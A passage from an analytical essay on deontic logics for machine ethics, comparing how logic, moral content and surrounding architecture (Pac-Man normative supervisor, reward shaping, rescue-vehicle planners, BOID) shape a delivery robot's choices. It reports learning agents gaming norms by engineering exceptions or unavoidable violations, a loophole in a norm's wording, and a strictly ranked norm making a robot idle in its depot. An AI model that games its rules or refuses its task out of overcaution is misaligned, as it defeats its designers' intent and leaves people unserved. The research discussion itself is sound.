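The reasons also matter to people who want an explanation. Lyon and van Berkel present their procedure's proofs as explanations of an agent's duties, but the proof of a duty would be the same whether the designer had marked a choice as ideal because it maximises welfare or because it keeps a promise. To tell Ben's family why it left him in the street, the robot would also need a record of the properties that made continuing ideal.

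## What changes a machine's behaviour: the logic, the moral content or the rest of the system

The verdicts about Ana and Ben are a first test of the practical fixing claim, that a change of logic alone can change what a machine does. Where two rows of the table differ in their verdicts, the difference comes from the logic if the rows have the same moral content, and from the content if they have the same logic.

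| Moral content | Logic or variant | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| A set of ideal worlds | Standard deontic logic | Whatever it does in all of them |
| Values of the four outcomes | Stit logic, best history | Continue |
| Values of the four outcomes | Stit logic, dominance | Either |
| Values of the four outcomes | Stit logic, orthodox act utilitarianism | Continue if the passer-by calls, otherwise help |
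| Values of the four outcomes | Stit logic, expected value | Help if a call is less than 75% likely, continue if it is more likely |
| Values of the four outcomes | Cignarale's logic, two equally likely worlds | Help |
| V: the robot left Ben | Meyer's logic | Help |
| V: the robot broke its promise | Meyer's logic | Continue |
| V: Ben got no help | Meyer's logic | Either |
| V: Ben got no help | Meyer's logic, strong permission | Help, the only permitted act |
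| Two unranked rules | Input/output logic (meet), default logic (disjunctive account) | Either |
| Two unranked rules | Input/output logic (join), default logic (conflict account) | Both, which is impossible |
| Two unranked rules | Default logic without floating conclusions | Nothing |
| Two rules, rescue stronger | Default logic | Help |
| Two rules, promise stronger | Default logic | Continue |
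| Weights of 1 for the promise and 2 for the rescue | Engesser and Ciabattoni's procedure | Help |

With the same four values, the robot may have a duty to continue, a duty to help or a free choice, depending on how the logic defines "ought". This supports the practical claim, although the expected-value definition also uses a probability that the dominance definition ignores. The moral content makes just as much difference. Meyer's logic gives all three results for different meanings of V, and default logic reverses its verdict when the designer reverses the ranking.

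In this table, changing the logic reverses the robot's duty only where the designer supplied values. With rules or a violation condition, the logics differ in how much freedom they leave the robot, but none turns a duty to help Ben into a duty to continue. This is probably because a list of values doesn't include a method for choosing under uncertainty, so the method has to come from the definition of "ought", whereas a ranking of two rules already settles which matters more.

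In five of the rows, the logic doesn't select a single act, so another part of the system has to. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes a simple design called Dalmas, in which the norms determine which acts are permissible and the agent performs the one whose outcome it prefers most. If the robot prefers to save battery power and Ana lives at the top of a hill, it will help Ben simply because that uses less power. Several acts may still tie for the best outcome.

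### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Working systems show how norms interact with goals a machine has already learned. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) attached a theorem prover to a reinforcement learner that plays Pac-Man. Pac-Man must eat 97 food pellets in a maze while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. Touching a ghost normally ends the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared" for a while and it can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a norm against eating ghosts.

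The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations to the kind of defeasible logic that Dennis and Perea del Olmo used. Before each move, the system goes through these steps:

1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts.
2. The prover works out which of the available moves the norms forbid.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the learned policy selects the most promising of the rest.
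4. If all moves are forbidden, the supervisor scores each by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates. The policy then chooses among the moves with the highest score.

The researchers ran 1,000 games with each set of norms. These are the results for a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
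| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

A single norm almost eliminated ghost-eating without reducing the number of wins. Training had a similar effect. A second policy, whose training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, ate only 0.067 ghosts per game with no norms and 0.02 with the norm. Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man can be forced to break the norm only in a passage between two scared ghosts, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance.

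Pac-Man wins few games in the fourth row partly because of how the supervisor and the policy interact. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, but its policy had learned to use them. When the supervisor removes the policy's first choice, the second choice may be to stand still, and Pac-Man can then stay stuck until a ghost catches it. In the fifth row, Pac-Man can't win because some of the food is in the forbidden areas.

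The researchers also tried permitting Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had eaten one. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man violated the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain prohibition. The researchers suspect that the extra rewards had taught the learner to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. Pac-Man clearly ate more ghosts, but the rise in violations is small enough to be due to chance.

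The fourth step of the procedure is a moral rule that does not belong to the logic. The supervisor calculates the scores by counting rules in its log, without using the prover's conclusions. Every rule counts equally, so a designer who writes one prohibition as two gives it twice the weight. If the robot had unranked duties to deliver and to help Ben, each act would comply with one rule and violate the other. The scores would be equal, so the learned policy would determine what the robot does. If that policy had been trained on rewards for deliveries, the robot would presumably continue to Ana.

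### What counts as eating a ghost

Pac-Man can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, so the norm about eating ghosts has no effect until the designer specifies when a move counts as eating one. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an earlier paper on the same system by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, does this with constitutive norms, which classify facts or acts. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and no more than one cell away from the cell that Pac-Man would enter.

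The ghost might not move into that cell, so many of the moves that count as eating a ghost would not harm it. The researchers call this a "cautious" model of action. If a move counted as eating a ghost only when the ghost was already in the cell, Pac-Man would have more permitted moves and would probably eat more ghosts, even with the same prohibition and logic.

The robot's designer faces the same decision. Suppose the robot must never abandon a person who has collapsed. The designer could count continuing to Ana as abandoning Ben if there is any chance that nobody will call an ambulance, or only if Ben is certain to get no help. The robot must help Ben under the first, more cautious description but not under the second. Choosing between strong and ordinary permission in Meyer's logic makes the same difference. A designer can therefore get the same change in behaviour by redefining "permitted"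 or by redescribing the acts, so whether the decision belongs to the logic or the content depends partly on where the designer writes it down.

A description can also miss a case. In a preliminary test in which only blue ghosts were off-limits, Pac-Man ate a blue ghost without breaking the norm as written. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered the power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the game made the ghost scared only after Pac-Man had moved. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so the move did not count as eating a scared ghost. Neufeld and colleagues added rules against entering such cells when a ghost was near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. With a better-trained policy, it ate none in 1,000 games even without these rules.

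### Putting norms into the reward

The supervisor leaves the learned policy unchanged, but other systems use norms during training. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives each norm a violation condition, written in temporal logic, and the learner loses points whenever that condition holds. Like Meyer's logic, this approach derives from Anderson's idea of linking obligations to violations.

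Complying with a norm and not violating it are logically the same, but rewarding a learner for compliance can produce different behaviour from punishing it for violations. An agent also complies with a norm when the norm doesn't apply, so it could collect points by making its task last longer. A delivery robot rewarded for every minute in which it broke no promise would have a reason to arrive as late as it could.

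Learning also changes the effect of a ranking. If one norm has strict priority over everything else, the learner will give up any amount of success elsewhere to make a violation of that norm slightly less likely. According to the paper, an agent may then ignore its other norms and its task. For example, if the robot's highest norm is never to injure a pedestrian, and every trip carries a tiny risk of injury, the robot will stay in its depot. In prioritised default logic, the same ranking would matter only in situations where the norm against injury conflicted with another rule. The paper's solution is to let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

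*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* draws on the Jiminy to determine which norms apply during training. Its pipeline, called π-NoCCHIO, works in these steps:

1. The designer supplies norms. In the main example, a simulated taxi must not speed and must not stop on the road.
2. Advisors that represent different stakeholders supply arguments about whether each norm applies in the current situation. An argument for an exception can defeat a norm, and a further argument can defeat the exception.
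3. If the taxi breaks a norm that still applies, the system turns the violation into a number.
4. The learner uses these numbers together with its reward for the task, and gives priority to compliance.

A separate algorithm extracts exceptions from data about behaviour, so that people don't have to write all of them by hand.

Another problem identified in the thesis is norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms by bringing about an exception. If the robot need not keep its promises when its battery is low, it might learn to drain its battery before an inconvenient delivery. This would not count as a violation under a logic that handled the exception correctly. The designer would have to add a norm against creating exceptions on purpose, or change how the robot learns.

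### Five rescuers with the same planner

A simulation with a close resemblance to the robot's case comes from Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*. A rescue vehicle has orders to save a particular person before a deadline, and may pass other people in need on the way. Some areas are hazardous, and a norm forbids entering them. The researchers gave five versions of the vehicle the same planning program and ran each on the same 1,000 random maps. In one set of runs, crossing a hazard broke the norm but cost no extra time:

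| Version | How it behaves | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follows its orders and ignores everything else | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up others if this raises its utility score | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Follows its orders but avoids hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Avoids hazards and picks up others if this raises its score | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | As above, but only if it can still complete the assigned rescue | 81.1% |

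The dutiful version rescued an average of 1.54 people and the utilitarian-deontic version 1.36, so the dutiful version's commitment didn't reduce the number rescued. In the robot's place, the dutiful version would continue to Ana however badly Ben was hurt, because helping him would prevent it from delivering the medicine.

In another set of runs, entering a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one. The amoral version completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues, and the deontic version completed 81.3%. The moral rules were the same as before, so the longer entry time alone made avoiding hazards an advantage instead of a handicap.

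The utilitarian version also rescued fewer people in these runs than the dutiful one, which is odd for an agent that is supposed to maximise good outcomes. Part of the reason may be how it calculates utility. It counts only what happens up to the moment the vehicle picks up the extra person, adding 50 points for having them on board and subtracting points for time, hazards and any deaths so far. It leaves out the possibility that the assigned person will die later because of the detour. Most utilitarians would include that, so the result is evidence against this way of calculating utility rather than against utilitarianism.

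### Choices that remain within one ethical theory

Peterson and Broersen (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI*, used computer simulations to study automated ethical decisions. They started from an existing example in machine ethics and assumed consequentialism and rational choice theory, the theory of how to choose consistently given one's goals and beliefs. They argue that even under these assumptions, reasonable people can disagree about technical choices that have ethical effects. They also argue that these choices are value-laden and that nobody can explain them as decisions made by the system.

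For example, if the robot maximises expected value, it ought to continue when the chance that a passer-by will call an ambulance is above 75%, and help Ben when it is below. Suppose a passer-by called an ambulance in seven of nine earlier emergencies on that street. That is 78%, so the robot ought to continue. But a common correction for small samples adds one imaginary case with a call and one without, which makes eight calls in eleven cases, or 73%. The robot then ought to help Ben. The values, observations, ethical theory and logic are the same in both calculations, and the verdict depends on a statistical convention that neither the theory nor the logic settles.

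### The order of beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

The BOID architecture makes an agent's priorities part of its design. Broersen, Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre developed it between 2000 and 2003, and its name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, sets out a simplified version. The agent has a set of if-then rules of each kind, and every rule has a priority. The agent reasons as follows:

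1. It starts from what it observes.
2. It finds the rules whose conditions it has established and whose conclusions do not contradict anything it has already concluded.
3. It applies the rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion.
4. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new.

A planning program then looks for actions that would bring about the conclusions.

Suppose the robot intends to deliver the medicine it promised Ana and has an obligation to help anyone who has collapsed, as Ben has. It continues to Ana if its intentions rank above its obligations, and helps Ben if the order is reversed. Broersen calls this order of priorities the agent's type. Priorities are moral content, so the difference in behaviour doesn't come from the logic.

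Another of Broersen's examples does support the practical claim. You intend to go to a party. If you go, you want to drive there, and you are obliged to drink with your friends. If you drive, you intend not to drink. Intentions rank highest, then obligations, then desires. BOID first derives that you go to the party. It then derives that you drink, because the obligation to drink outranks the desire to drive, and after that it derives that you drive. The intention not to drink applies only at this point, when BOID has already derived that you drink, so you both drink and drive.

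The result would be different if the agent could also reason backwards, from "if I drive, I don't drink" to "if I drink, I don't drive". This conclusion would have the priority of an intention and so outrank the desire to drive. The agent would then drink and not drive. The rules and their priorities are the same in both cases, so a change of logic can reverse a verdict even when the content consists of ranked rules, at least when one rule's conclusion triggers another.

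The planner's place in the system also affects what the machine does. BOID resolves conflicts before it looks for a plan, and Broersen asks why an agent should reason about something it cannot bring about. A robot with this design could decide to help Ben, set aside the delivery, and only then discover that it isn't strong enough to lift him.

Broersen also says that deontic stit logic and dynamic deontic logic follow consequentialism, while input/output logic and prioritised default logic follow rule consequentialism. Neither label fits well, since V need not be about consequences and default logic accepts rules whether or not following them does any good. Broersen remarks, more accurately, that the real moral source in such a system is the programmer who provided the rules.

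### Agents with different logics and different preferences

Sun and Robaldo, in *Logic and Games for Ethical Agents in Normative Multi-agent Systems*, treat the choice of logic as part of an agent's character. They describe four types of agent, each of which combines one of the four operations of input/output logic with a method for ranking its options:

| Type | Operation | How it ranks its options |
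|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Simple-minded (out₁) | By its own utility, with norms only as a tie-breaker |
| Negatively impartial | Basic (out₂) | Options that are not forbidden come first, then by utility |
| Positively impartial | Reusable (out₃) | Options that are explicitly permitted or required come first, then by utility |
| Moral | Basic reusable (out₄) | By how well they conform to the norms, with utility as a tie-breaker |

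The amoral agent gets the weakest operation because it wants as few obligations as possible. The moral agent gets the strongest because it accepts rules of inference even when they are slightly debatable.

The types differ in two ways, and either may cause a difference in their behaviour. Suppose the only norm is to help anyone who has collapsed, and the robot gets more utility from delivering the medicine. The amoral robot continues to Ana, and the other three help Ben. All four operations derive the duty to help, so the difference here comes entirely from the method of ranking.

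Changing only the operation can also change what the robot does. When the robot's duties depended on whether anyone had called an ambulance, and it lacked that information, out₁ gave it no duty. If standing still to save power has the most utility, a robot that ranks its options as the moral type does will stand still under out₁, but will deliver or help under out₄.

### The cost of reasoning

A robot also needs its answer in time. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to illustrate the difficulty. Ingredients that taste good separately may taste terrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are more than a billion combinations, and considering one per second would take about 34 years. Choosing which norms to keep in constrained input/output logic poses the same problem.

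Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Stenseke finds that most of the problems that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics pose for a machine are intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The result mainly concerns the hardest cases and agents that must always find the best answer. A robot with a few simple norms may never meet such a case.

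Deontic logics differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. For input/output logic with priorities, Sun and Robaldo prove that deciding whether the norms require a given course of action is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even a program that could decide any satisfiability question in a single step would probably need an exponential number of steps in the worst case. Deontic default logic is on the third level, which is probably harder still. In defeasible deontic logic, the time needed to derive all the conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the theory. The Pac-Man supervisor rarely had more than 50 rules to consider and took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions. Choosing the lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

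The speed depends on restricting the conclusion of each rule in the supervisor's logic to a simple sentence or its negation, so the logic can't derive a duty to "deliver or help". Sun and Robaldo suspect that a similar restriction would make their own problems tractable. A designer who needs fast answers may therefore choose a logic that can't express one of the verdicts in the table.

Slow reasoning can also change what a robot does without changing any verdict. Suppose the robot continues its current task until the prover finishes, and the prover takes ten minutes to derive a duty to help Ben. By then the robot may be at Ana's door. With a faster prover for the same logic, it would have stopped in time.

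### Changing only the logic

The clearest test of the practical claim would be to replace the logic in a working machine and leave everything else alone. The experiments with working systems had other aims:

| System | What the researchers varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man supervisor | The norms and the learned policy | The logic and the maze |
| Taxi with argumentative advisors | The learner and the taxi's environment | The use of arguments to decide which norms apply |
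| Rescue vehicle | The moral mechanism and the time cost of hazards | The planner and the maps |

The rescue vehicle comes closest, but each of its mechanisms combines a way of deciding with moral content, and none is a deontic logic. Farjami and colleagues compared several logics, but language models translated the content separately for each, and no machine acted on the results. The other evidence for the practical claim consists of proofs and worked examples.

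The Pac-Man supervisor would suit such an experiment because its reasoning program is a separate module, and Neufeld and colleagues plan to try alternatives to it. The norms would need to include conflicts or exceptions, because most deontic logics would forbid the same moves if given only a single prohibition.

Even when norms conflict, a different verdict might not change behaviour. Suppose we put the supervisor in the delivery robot, give it the two unranked rules, and replace its logic first with the meet and then with the join of constrained input/output logic. Under the meet, the robot ought to deliver or help, so the supervisor forbids only standing still, and the learned policy chooses between Ana and Ben. Under the join, the robot has both duties and every act violates at least one of them, so the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. Delivering and helping score equally and standing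 still scores lower, so the learned policy again chooses between Ana and Ben. The robot does the same thing in both cases, but its log records a violation only under the join.

If we used the version of default logic that leaves the robot with no duties, the supervisor would also allow it to stand still. With a policy trained only on rewards for deliveries, the robot would still continue to Ana, but with one trained mainly to save power, it might help neither Ana nor Ben.
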